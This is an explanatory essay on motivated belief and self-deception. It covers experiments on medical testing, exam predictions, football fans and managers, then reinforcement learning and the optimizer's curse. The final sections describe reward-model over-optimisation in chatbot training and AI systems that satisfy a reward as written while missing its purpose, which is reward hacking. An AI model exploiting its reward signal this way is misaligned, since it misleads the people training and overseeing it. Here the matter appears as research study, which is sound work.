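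Lack of information is a weaker explanation here than it was for the hurricane, because people who grew up with an affected parent generally know that they may have inherited the disease. A preference for not knowing is more plausible, since the test can't lead to a cure and people would have to live with bad news until their symptoms began. But someone who refused the test for that reason could still take the risk seriously, and might save more or retire a few years early. The people in the study apparently behaved as if the risk were close to zero. Oster and colleagues therefore explain their results with Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Without the test, a person can enjoy expecting a long and healthy life, and an unfavourable result would permanently end that enjoyment.

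People who behave as if they were healthy may not feel sure that they are. Many decisions are all or nothing. If retiring early is worthwhile only when the chance of illness is above 60%, a person who correctly puts hers at 50% will keep working, just as she would if she put it at zero. People who have had the test may also be unusual, because some will have taken it when they were already thinking of changing their plans. The untested people's stated optimism is important because neither objection explains it.

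The disease also illustrates how an outcome stake can work against a decision stake. Suppose a woman at 50% risk is planning for a healthy life, so only a bad result would change what she does. Learning of a bad result now would let her make changes worth 30 units of well-being to her. At her true risk, the test is worth 15 units on average. If she has persuaded herself that her risk is 10%, the test seems worth only 3, and a slight dislike of clinics is enough to keep her from taking it.

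Now suppose the disease were twice as terrible, but she could do no more to prepare for it than before. Her outcome stake would double, and she would have a stronger wish to believe that she had escaped it, but the benefit of finding out would still be 30. If her estimate of her risk then fell to 5%, the test would seem to be worth 1.5. The worse disease would therefore make her less likely to take the test. The delay would also discourage her, because she would start to dread the disease as soon as she got the result, whereas most of the benefits of planning would arrive years later.

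A treatment that had to begin before symptoms appeared could raise the benefit of a timely diagnosis from 30 to several hundred, and then even a woman who put her risk at 10% would have good reason to find out. This implies that people avoid medical information most when a disease is frightening and they can do little about it.

People at risk of Huntington's don't ignore the evidence entirely. Oster and colleagues found that they were more likely to take the test when their risk of having the disease was higher, as one would expect if people seek information when they need it most. A woman whose hands have begun to shake finds it harder to believe that she is healthy, and she will soon face decisions that depend on the result. But by then she has already made many of the choices that an earlier test could have informed.

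## Does expecting or receiving the answer correct beliefs?

People at risk of Huntington's disease can go for decades without finding out whether they will develop it, but a student waiting for an exam mark will soon receive one. Expecting the mark may make her more realistic as she prepares for it, and receiving it could help her predict her next mark more accurately. People often do become more realistic while they wait, although some become too pessimistic. Receiving results every week corrects people's beliefs less than one might expect.

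### Knowing that the truth is coming

Drobner (2022), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, tested whether people respond differently to news about themselves when they expect to learn the whole truth. According to the working paper, 200 students in Munich took a short intelligence test, joined groups of four and stated their chances of holding each rank in the group. Drobner told students in half of the sessions that they would learn their true rank before they left, and told the rest that they never would. Every student then learned whether they had scored higher or lower than one randomly chosen member of their group, and stated their chances again. Everyone could win the same two-euro prize for accurate answers.

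Bayes' rule determines how far each student's expected rank should have moved. The table shows how much further students' expected ranks actually moved for each additional rank the rule required, so a perfect response would be 1.

| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Would never learn their rank | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Would learn their rank that day | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Students who expected to learn their rank responded about equally to good and bad news. Those who didn't expect to learn it took account of the strength of good news but almost ignored the strength of bad news. Drobner's explanation is that people get little pleasure from a flattering belief if it will be proved wrong within the hour. This fits models in which people weigh the pleasure of a belief against its disadvantages.

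Despite the 0.08, students did respond to bad news. They marked themselves down by roughly a third of a rank, whether the news should have moved them a little or a lot. The averages in the paper imply that students who would never learn their rank moved down by about 0.36 of a rank after bad news, and those who would learn it by about 0.43. As a group, the students who would never learn their rank did not end up detectably more optimistic than Bayes' rule allows.

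The evidence that expecting the truth caused the difference is also fairly weak. When Drobner compared the two groups' responses to bad news directly, the difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.067). Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, reproduced all of his results but found that 87 of the 200 students had given impossible answers. These students gave themselves some chance of being last in the group just after beating someone, or first just after losing to someone. Among the other 113, students who would never learn their rank scored 0.74 after good news and 0.44 after bad news, a difference that was no longer significant.

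With so many students removed, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Some of the impossible answers may also not have been careless. A student who can't bear to give up on first place would give one too, so removing these students could remove some of the motivated belief that the experiment was meant to detect.

Drobner also asked students how important such a test was for success at university and at work. Among students who would never learn their rank, those who had received bad news considered it less important than those who had received good news. There was no clear difference among students who expected to learn their rank. A person who accepts that she did badly can still protect her self-image by deciding that the test doesn't matter. However, the difference among students who would never learn their rank also lost significance when Batmanov and Grigoryeva removed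 the impossible answers.

Drobner suggests that earlier experiments on good and bad news may have had conflicting results partly because participants differed in whether they expected to learn the truth. In the psychological studies he reviewed, people estimated their chances of future misfortunes, so they couldn't learn the truth during the session. In 14 of the 15, people responded more to good news. Of the eight economic experiments, only in Coutts's were participants told that they would learn the truth, and they gave slightly more weight to bad news. But the two groups of studies differ in many other ways, and critics dispute whether the misfortune task measures optimism at all.

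### Real and hypothetical tasks

A student who expects a mark usually also expects to sit the exam. Armor and Sackett (2006), in *Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events*, separated these two expectations. They asked students to predict how well they would do on a task, such as finding as many as possible of 32 objects around a university campus in half an hour. Some students knew they would have to do the task. Others thought the question was hypothetical and learned they would have to do it only after making their predictions.

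| Task | What students expected | Average overestimate | Correlation between prediction and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 32 objects | Not to do it | 5.8 objects | 0.44 |
| Finding 32 objects | To do it | −0.8 objects | 0.76 |
| 20 test questions | Not to take the test | 2.5 questions | 0.05 |
| 20 test questions | To take the test | 0.0 questions | 0.52 |
| 20 test questions, later experiment | Not to take the test | 4.4 questions | −0.14 |
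| 20 test questions, later experiment | To take it but not learn their score | 2.2 questions | 0.57 |
| 20 test questions, later experiment | To take it and learn their score | 1.0 question | 0.45 |

Students who expected the task were more accurate as well as less optimistic. Their predictions correlated much more strongly with their results than the other group's did. If each student had just lowered an optimistic prediction by three questions to be safe, the average would have fallen, but the predictions would have been no better at distinguishing high scorers from low scorers. The two groups performed about equally well, so the improvement came from the predictions.

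In the later experiment, Armor and Sackett told some students they would mark their own tests, and had others seal their answers in an envelope addressed to the testing company. Expecting a score made no clear difference to the predictions students made before the test. With only about 25 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but expecting to take the test mattered more than expecting a score.

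Armor and Sackett think that people can picture a hypothetical test in general terms, as a measure of how clever they are, while someone about to take the test thinks about how tired she is and how little time she has. To check this, they asked 102 students to imagine a test that none of them would take. Students who imagined taking it then and there expected to get 13.6 of the 20 questions right, compared with 15.0 among students who imagined it without a time or place. Asking students to first list everything that might affect their performance did not lower their predictions.

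Students who took the test in the earlier experiments got about 10 questions right, so picturing the test vividly removed only a small part of the optimism. Either something besides vividness also matters in a real test, or imagining a test on request is a poor substitute for facing one.

### Bracing for disappointment

Greater realism before a result may also have an emotional purpose. James Shepperd, Judith Ouellette and Julie Fernandez (1996) asked students four times to predict their mark on an exam. Several weeks before the exam, students predicted higher marks than they earned. Their predictions were realistic just after the exam and when the professor arrived with the marked papers. As the professor called out names and handed the papers back, their predictions fell below their actual marks.

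The drop after the exam is easy to explain, since students had by then seen the questions and knew how they had coped. The final drop, which made their predictions less accurate, is harder to explain that way because they learned nothing new about their own papers between the professor's arrival and the calling of names. Their predictions also couldn't help them prepare, since the exam was over.

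In the University of Florida's *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst* (1996), Shepperd explained that a bad result hurts less when people expect it, and a result better than a pessimistic prediction is a pleasant surprise. Students with low self-esteem lowered their predictions more readily than others. This bracing is also motivated belief, although it produces pessimism.

The same researchers asked students twice in one term how much they would earn in their first job. Only final-year students who were looking for work straight away lowered their estimates. They may have been bracing for bad news, but they may also have learned from job advertisements and interviews what employers would pay. Armor and Sackett describe these students' estimates as accurate, which fits either explanation.

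Other evidence suggests that bracing works. *The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism* (2010) reports that students who predicted higher marks felt worse after learning their results, even when their actual marks were the same. The optimists felt no better than anyone else just before the results, so their optimism apparently brought no pleasure at that point to offset the later disappointment. Brunnermeier and Parker's model leaves out disappointment, so it can explain why optimism fades as a result approaches but not why people become pessimistic.

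Armor and Sackett found weak evidence of the same timing. After the test, students who were about to learn their scores underestimated them by 1.1 questions on average, while those who would never learn them underestimated by about half a question. The underestimate among students awaiting their scores fell just short of statistical significance. Expecting a score had no clear effect on predictions made before the test, so people may start bracing for a bad result only once they can do nothing but wait for it.

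Expecting results soon can also change the results. Time reported an experiment in which researchers varied how soon students would receive their marks. Students who expected to wait longer were more likely to predict very high marks, which they seldom earned. On average, those who expected the longest wait scored at the 40th percentile and those who expected the shortest wait at the 60th. The 230 students who had declined to take part averaged the 50th. People who expect results soon may therefore predict lower results but achieve higher ones, so a modest prediction that would have been right for someone with longer to wait could be too low for them.

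### A season of football results

Expecting an answer can change beliefs only for as long as the person waits. Economists often argue that repeated experience corrects beliefs more lastingly, because people who keep being wrong will eventually notice. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, tested this in conditions that seemed ideal for learning. Each week of the 2008 season, they asked American football fans to predict the winner and margin of every game. Fans could earn up to $3.50 a week, losing 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins, and the most accurate fan each week won a $50 gift card. Everyone's earnings appeared on a website.

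The 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys picked their favourite team to win 69% of the time, but those teams won 50% of their games. The bias dipped early in the season, then grew again, and was as strong after four months as after four weeks. Fans were similarly optimistic when Simmons and Massey offered larger prizes, so loyalty alone is unlikely to explain the bias.

Over the season, fans became better at judging which games their favourite team would win, but they remained too optimistic about its chances overall. Massey and colleagues distinguish this skill, which they call discrimination, from bias. Discrimination is how well a person's predictions separate likely events from unlikely ones. A weather forecaster whose temperatures are always ten degrees too high is biased, but can still be good at telling warm days from cold ones. Fans did not improve at predicting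 games between other teams, which they presumably followed less closely.

Massey and colleagues suggest that experience gives fans better information and also more ways to justify the prediction they want to make. This is plausible, though the evidence for learning depends on the measure, since fans got better at picking winners but not at predicting margins. They were optimistic on both measures.

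The bias was strongest when the bookmakers' odds made a game close to even, with fans picking their own team about 70% of the time. This agrees with Kunda's view of ambiguous evidence. Picking one's own team in an even game doesn't lower the chance of being right, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared in the predicted margins. The researchers compared close and one-sided games but did not vary the ambiguity themselves, so other differences between the games could matter.

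Football may be a less favourable setting for learning than it looks, because each game gave fans little information about the size of their bias, even though feedback arrived every week and nobody could dispute the score. Suppose a fan believes that his team has a 70% chance of winning each week, when the true figure is 50%, and the team wins eight of its 16 games. That record is only about four times as likely if the true chance is 50% as if it is 70%, so a fan who started out confident could reasonably keep some of that confidence. This is a weaker excuse for fans who had followed the team for many seasons, or who could have looked up the bookmakers' odds.

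### Managers who misremember their rankings

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied about 230 managers of food and beverage stores who competed for bonuses every quarter. The typical bonus was worth 22% of a manager's basic pay for the quarter, and each manager regularly received a table showing everyone's rank. The researchers asked the managers to predict which fifth of the ranking they would be in next time, and to recall how they had done in an earlier quarter, whose results they had received about two months before.

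Huffman and colleagues compared managers' predictions with those of a statistical model based on each manager's past results. By that standard, 48% of managers were overconfident and 21% were underconfident. On average, managers placed themselves half a quintile too high, or about ten percentile points. Managers who had seen many rankings were about as overconfident as those who had seen few.

A manager might know something that past rankings don't show, such as that a rival shop nearby is closing. Huffman and colleagues built a model in which managers reasoned correctly from whatever private information would best explain their predictions. That information had to take an implausible form, and the model still did not fit the data well. A model in which managers remembered their past results too favourably fit better.

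Managers at the very top remembered their results accurately, while those below made many more mistakes, mostly in their own favour. This is partly because managers in the bottom fifth can only err upwards. But if managers had simply forgotten, those at the top should have erred downwards, and they mostly did not. Managers with the most flattering memories were also especially likely to be overconfident about the future.

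The link doesn't prove that bad memory caused the overconfidence. A manager who wants to think well of herself could distort both her memories and her predictions without basing one on the other. Overconfident managers also performed no worse than the rest. If their optimism didn't lower their bonuses, they had little reason to question it beyond the rankings themselves.

Fernbach and Walters (2021) found similar memories among investors. In three studies with about 900 people in total, they report that investors remembered their past investments as better than they had been, which made them overconfident about how they would do in future. The economist Conlon lists other work that found both biased expectations and biased memories, including about people's self-control. Psychologists have also found that people misremember their own forecasts as closer to what happened than they were, so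 someone can remember a result perfectly and still not notice that she was wrong about it.

### Which feedback corrects beliefs?

The fans and the managers stayed biased despite frequent, definite results, so feedback of this kind isn't enough to correct beliefs. Feedback has worked better where people had less opportunity to forget it or explain it away. The students who had just sat their exam predicted their marks realistically. Zimmermann's participants took bad news into account straight after hearing it, though much of its effect had faded a month later.

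A fan or a manager could easily explain away a bad result. A fan can blame a defeat on an injury or a late mistake by the referee and tell himself that his prediction was almost right. The managers' ranks depended partly on a visit from an undercover customer and on how neighbouring stores performed, so a manager who dropped twenty places could blame either one. She might be right about that quarter, but if she explains away every bad quarter and takes the good ones at face value, her record will never lower her opinion of herself.

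The evidence is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

| Condition | What an experiment varied | What rests on comparing people or studies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whether or how soon students expected the answer (Drobner; the experiment in Time) | Students were realistic just after an exam |
| Frequent | Not varied in these studies | Fans and managers stayed biased despite regular results |
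| Unambiguous | How clear the patterns were in Engelmann and colleagues' shock and loss experiments, though this was evidence and not feedback | Fans were most biased about even games |
| Hard to blame on something else | Not varied in these studies | Fans and managers had ready excuses |
| Hard to forget | How long after feedback Zimmermann measured beliefs, and how much he paid people to recall it | Managers with flattering memories were more overconfident |

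Forecasting tournaments, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock have helped to run, come close to meeting all of these conditions. Participants estimate the probability that an event will happen by a fixed deadline, such as a government falling by June. The organisers apply a scoring rule to every forecast and publish the scores. A forecaster can still insist that the government nearly fell, but her forecast and score stay on the record.

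However, tournaments are not an ideal test of whether feedback corrects wishful beliefs. People volunteer for them, and many may care more about their score than about which government survives. If these people forecast well, it may be because they had little motivated belief to correct. A better test would be to recruit people who badly want a particular outcome, as the football fans did, and publish the scores of a randomly chosen half.

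## Do real consequences keep the brain's own value estimates accurate?

Most of the forecasts that guide people's lives are never publicly scored. A woman considering a job change immediately feels that the idea is good or bad, before anything has happened to show whether she is right. Her reaction depends on a value estimate, a learned prediction of how good a situation or plan will turn out to be. In many theories of the brain, ideas with high value estimates hold a person's attention and guide her actions, while ideas with low estimates fade.

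Some of these estimates will be too high, and a search for the best idea will tend to pick the ideas they overrate. Evaluator exploitation means choosing a thought or plan because its value has been overestimated. One hypothesis is that real consequences limit it. The woman takes the job, it is worse than she expected, and her estimate falls. If this hypothesis is right, motivated belief should survive mainly where consequences are weak, late or absent. None of the experiments on payments, stakes or feedback measured evaluator exploitation directly, so the case for this hypothesis rests on theory, an analogy with AI and indirect evidence about people.

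### How a value estimate learns

The theory comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and computer programs learn from rewards by trial and error. A standard method is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton invented in the 1980s, according to *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, an online essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. At each step, the learner compares what it expected with what it now has:

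prediction error = actual reward + (discount × next estimate) − current estimate

The discount is a number slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The learner then moves its current estimate by some fraction of the error.

Suppose a man passes a bakery and values going in at 6. Inside, he finds only yesterday's bread, which he values at 2. He has eaten nothing yet, so his reward is 0. With a discount of 0.9, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 6, or −4.2. If he corrects a fifth of the error, his estimate of the value of going in falls from 6 to about 5.2. He then eats the bread and enjoys it as little as he expected, so the prediction error is 0 and his estimate for the bread stays at 2.

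His estimate of the bakery fell before he had tasted anything, because the correction came from his estimate of the stale bread. If he had wrongly valued that bread at 8, the error would have been +1.2, and his estimate of the bakery would have risen. One mistaken estimate can keep another wrong in this way until an actual reward arrives or fails to arrive.

The neurotransmitter dopamine seems to carry something like this error. In the classic account, which The Transmitter (2024) summarises in a podcast, dopamine changes when an expected reward fails to arrive or an unexpected one does. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded this pattern in monkeys, whose dopamine neurons fired in a burst when juice came as a surprise. Once a signal reliably preceded the juice, the burst came at the signal instead, and if the juice then failed to appear, the firing dipped at the moment it was due. The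 formula predicts all of this, since the surprise now comes with the signal.

Critics of this account include the podcast's guest, Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, who has proposed a different role for dopamine in learning. Dopamine often rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward. The standard formula doesn't predict this, although a modified version can reproduce it. Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain assigns a value to each option before choosing. The formula describes much of the dopamine activity in simple tasks with rewards such as juice, but those tasks are very different from forming opinions about house prices.

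### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Imagine a woman choosing between 100 plans that are all worth exactly 0, though she doesn't know this. Her estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Her estimate for the plan that looks best will still be about 2.5 on average, because she is picking the plan she overestimates most.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has only three options, yet the best-looking one scores 0.85 on average. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in value, because a plan that is far better than the others tends to win on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the disappointment is smaller in this case after correcting an error in their simulations.

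This example involves no motivated belief. A person can make unbiased estimates, choose the highest and be disappointed nearly every time, so disappointment with one's own plans isn't necessarily a sign of wishful thinking. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". For example, if the plans' true values varied as much as the errors did, the woman should move each score halfway to the average. But she needs to know roughly how large her errors are, and she may be wrong about that too.

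She can also correct her estimates through experience. Suppose she tries the plan that scored 2.5, and each trial corrects a fifth of the remaining error. If she sticks with it for five trials, the overestimate falls to about 0.8. But after one trial its score is down to 2.0, and a rival that typically scores about 2.15 looks better. If she always switches to the best-looking plan, she spreads the five trials over several plans, and her favourite at the end still scores about 1.7. She would need 57 trials on average to bring all 100 scores down to 0.8 or less, which is feasible when choosing lunch but not when choosing a career or a marriage.

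If a person never tries a plan, consequences can't correct her estimate of its value. This is especially likely when a plan looks bad, because she has no reason to try it and find out it is better than it looks. Learning from consequences therefore corrects undue optimism about what people do more reliably than undue pessimism about what they avoid.

### Where the corrections come from

Byrnes proposes in detail how the brain gets corrections that don't depend on its own guesses. In *Two subsystems*, he assigns more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex and the striatum, to a "learning subsystem" that acquires everything it knows during a person's lifetime. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a "steering subsystem" whose circuits are largely innate. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this a remarkable synthesis, though the article's author had proposed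 a related idea in 2016. Byrnes presents much of the scheme as his own view, not as settled neuroscience.

One of his examples is a person who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. Nothing pleasant happens during the thirty seconds on the stairs, but the person keeps climbing because the learned estimate for "I'm getting my sweater" is high and the steering subsystem, lacking better information, uses that estimate. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits detect the warmth, and their signal overrides the estimate. If the two differ, the brain corrects the estimate, using the innate signal as ground truth.

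Byrnes applies the same idea to David Burns's story about overcoming his fear of heights. A drama teacher had Burns stand on top of a twelve-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then suddenly calm, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders. On Byrnes's reading, innate circuits eventually shut off the alarm because nothing was happening, and the predictors producing the fear learned from the correction. If Burns had climbed down after five minutes, they would have learned nothing. One anecdote can't confirm the mechanism, but it illustrates why avoiding something can preserve a false estimate of it.

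"Ground truth" here means only the innate signals of warmth, pain or pleasure, which depend partly on what a person is thinking. Byrnes notes that he can make himself laugh alone in bed by remembering something funny, and that the pleasure counts as a real reward. It seems to follow that a comforting falsehood can persist even when value estimates are accurate. If a voter enjoys thinking that her party runs the economy well, her estimate that the thought will be enjoyable is correct, so there is no prediction error to change it. Her belief about the economy may still be false. Motivated belief of this kind isn't evaluator exploitation, and better value learning wouldn't remove it.

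### How wishes get round the evidence

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes (2023) argues that factual beliefs have a separate source of correction, because the brain's model of the world learns by predicting upcoming sensory input, not from rewards. A man who hopes to find his wallet full of cash will believe it is empty when he opens it and sees no cash.

But people choose what to look at. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can't simply decide to believe it, but he can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty and avoid thinking about why he chose them. His model of the world then learns in the normal way from a lopsided sample. Byrnes calls control over attention and action a loophole that lets desires influence beliefs.

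The loophole also exists within a person's own thinking. Someone working out how to open a coconut imagines it open and searches for steps that would lead there, and because that outcome is attractive, she keeps searching. An engineer who asks how her new design might fail has to imagine it failing, which is unpleasant, so she will be tempted to stop early. This may be why the students in Babcock and colleagues' study overlooked the weaknesses in their own side of a lawsuit until they were told to list them.

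This account has trouble explaining worry. A parent whose child is late home may think of one disaster after another without wanting any of them. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention, which anxiety captures much as a bad itch does. That is plausible, but without an independent way to tell voluntary from involuntary attention, the theory could explain either hopeful or fearful thoughts after the fact. It also does not explain why Engelmann and colleagues' anxious participants leaned towards seeing safe patterns.

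Byrnes thinks people learn to resist the loophole when mistakes hurt them directly. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. Political errors have no such immediate consequence for the person who makes them. He suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could help a little.

Caplan draws the same contrast between private and political beliefs, but the "lookout" he describes should make people careful even the first time a lot is at stake. If people instead learn to be careful by suffering the consequences of their mistakes, they should not be careful in important decisions of a kind they have never faced before. The students in Nairobi who could win a month's income on unfamiliar puzzles worked longer but mostly did no better. This result is closer to what the learning account predicts, although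 the puzzles did not involve anything the students wanted to believe.

### Looking at fewer plans

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, gives a different reason why people don't fool themselves more than they do. In essays from 2022, he imagines a mother who can choose whether her son will care about working hard or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. The two versions of the boy behave alike at first. Then the one who cares about her ratings realises that she has a crush on the gym teacher and gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time near the teacher. As he gets cleverer, he finds stranger plans that earn even higher ratings and have nothing to do with work.

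The first boy also chooses his plans using estimates that may be wrong. But he has no interest in a plan that merely looks like hard work to him, so he doesn't search for flaws in his own judgment. Turner argues that people are mostly like this boy. Someone deciding how to spend a day with his brother might think of five plans and choose the one that sounds most fun. He doesn't search all conceivable plans for the one that would produce the strongest feeling of "fun" in his head.

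Turner's explanation depends on how errors are distributed. With the bell-shaped errors of the earlier example, searching more widely makes surprisingly little difference.

| Plans compared, all worth 0 | Average score of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Comparing a million plans instead of five only quadruples the overestimate. A short search gives much more protection if a few plans are wildly misleading. Suppose one plan in 10,000 scores a thousand points too high. Someone who compares five plans has a 0.05% chance of encountering one, while someone who compares 100,000 will almost certainly encounter one. Turner describes such a case, in which the second boy discovers that a meaningless scribble on a blackboard raises his mother's rating from 9 to 10 million. It is unclear whether human judgment has flaws of that size, but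 addictive drugs and skilled fraud suggest that it has some large ones.

A commenter on Turner's argument pointed out that even the well-meaning boy could read some popular neuroscience, overestimate what surgery can do, and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner agreed that the boy could make this mistake and claimed only that he wouldn't seek it out. Turner also accepts that one desire can exploit another. A person who wants a golden laptop may argue that buying it would stimulate the economy and so help others, because that argument appeals to her wish to do good. Turner thinks this is what people commonly call motivated reasoning, and it is the clearest description in his essays of evaluator exploitation within one human mind.

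*AGI will have learnt utility functions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is less reassuring about planning. It argues that a planner using an imperfect learned score ends up exploiting the score's errors, because it pushes towards unfamiliar situations where the score is mistakenly high. Turner wouldn't deny that this happens to a planner that aims only for a high score. The disagreement is about whether capable minds have to plan that way.

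Byrnes's corrections come after a person has acted, and Turner's short search limits errors beforehand, so both could be right. But they predict different things about plans that people have considered and never tried. If consequences are the main thing keeping value estimates accurate, we should expect people to seriously overrate those plans. If people avoid large errors by considering few options and not seeking out misleading ones, they would overrate even untried plans only slightly.

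### The same problem in AI training

AI developers can observe this kind of exploitation more directly. To train a chatbot, they often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and teach a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call it over-optimisation when this training goes on so long that the scores keep rising while the answers get worse by the standards of the people the reward model was meant to represent.

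Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton systematically studied the over-optimisation of reward models in 2022. To measure true quality cheaply, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They found that over-optimisation was milder when the imitating model was larger or had more training data.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used the same approach to test whether fresh judgments solve the problem. In each of four rounds, a small language model answered 1,000 instructions, and the gold model judged pairs of its answers. The researchers trained a new reward model on those judgments, then trained the language model against the new score. Fresh judgments matter because training produces answers unlike those the earlier reward model learned from. Judging the new answers is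 like trying the plans that currently look best.

Collecting new judgments over several rounds helped considerably. In the first round, training the language model too far from its starting point drove its gold score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed above zero at similar distances. The best results came from keeping all the old judgments and adding the new ones, which is roughly what the managers in Huffman and colleagues' study failed to do when they misremembered their past rankings.

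The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every setup the researchers tried. Average scores also made the reward model look better than it was. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores, the reward model's scores still diverged from the gold model's as training went on.

They also varied where each round of training began. Returning the language model to its original state each time was the most reliable choice. When it continued from where the last round had ended, it failed to recover from over-optimising for the old scores, even though its reward model was now learning from fresh judgments. People can't return to their original state, so this part of the comparison may be less encouraging.

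The training method also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training ran to its mathematical optimum, the chance of each answer would be

trained chance ∝ starting chance × exp(score / β)

where β (beta) is the strength of the penalty. Caplin and Leahy's formula for wishful thinking has the same form, with the expert's probability in place of the starting chance. In both cases, the restraint limits how far the result can drift without making the score or the wish any more truthful. The difference is that Caplin and Leahy's person distorts what she believes will happen, while the language model changes what it does.

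These experiments used small models and a simulated judge, so they can't show how well real human feedback would work. The gold model scores answers consistently, and the researchers count any answer that fools it as a success. Human judges get tired, change their minds, and can reward an answer that only sounds right. In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed AI that learns mainly from experience, with user feedback helping to identify and correct faults in its reward function. Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the plan wouldn't work because AI systems tend to satisfy a reward as written but miss its purpose.

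Correction can therefore make a value estimate match a reward more closely even when the reward is a poor guide. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes discusses limiting how much rewards can change an AI system's desires. This can help when the reward is faulty, but it makes the system's eventual aims depend more on what it happened to learn early. Similarly, a person's first dose of an addictive drug may correct her estimate of how good it will feel, even though she would have been better off with the error. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a tension in applying the idea of reward to humans. A reward has to be simple enough to match an innate signal, but it is also supposed to be what a person is ultimately trying to achieve.

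### Does the human evidence fit?

Accuracy payments are a weak test of whether consequences correct value estimates, so we can infer little when they fail. Offering a survey respondent a dollar for the correct unemployment rate gives her a reason to be accurate but no new information about the rate. She also usually answers each question once, so she can't learn by trial and error which habits of thought earn the money.

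The football fans are harder to explain, because they did get regular results. They picked their own teams to win about 19 percentage points too often. If they had corrected a fifth of the remaining error each week, the excess would have fallen to about one point between week 4 and week 17. Even correcting one fiftieth a week would have removed nearly a quarter of it. Massey and colleagues found no lasting decline. Bad luck can't explain this, since lucky and unlucky weeks should roughly cancel out across hundreds of fans.

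So the simplest version of the hypothesis is wrong, at least if picking one's own team reflects an estimate of its chances. Byrnes's account suggests two ways a modified version could still be right. Fans may focus on an injury or the referee and so learn the wrong lesson from a defeat. Or their brains may be learning the value of the hopeful thought itself, which is pleasant all week and costs a few cents on Sunday. In that case, consequences do keep the value estimate accurate, and the estimate favours wishful thinking. Both explanations were devised for other purposes, and nobody has tested either on the fans.

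Turner's emphasis on search suggests that people who know more might be more biased, because they have more material from which to build a convenient argument. Well-informed partisans gave more partisan answers in Prior and colleagues' surveys, but the difference disappeared so easily that they are unlikely to have firmly convinced themselves. There is therefore little evidence for this version of the idea.

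Other cases fit the hypothesis better. People who avoid the test for Huntington's disease never receive the correction, like the woman who never tries a plan. The managers who securitised mortgages had plenty of feedback, most of it good until 2006, so a manager who learned from consequences would have become more confident about buying. Her estimate could have accurately summarised her experience until the crash.

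Rare disasters are even harder to learn about from personal experience. Most healthy people who refuse a vaccine avoid a sore arm and come to no harm, so their value estimates for refusing may rise, and the few who die because they refused can't learn from the outcome. Other people can see the pattern in death records, but only by relying on statistics that someone else collected, which they can choose not to read or believe.
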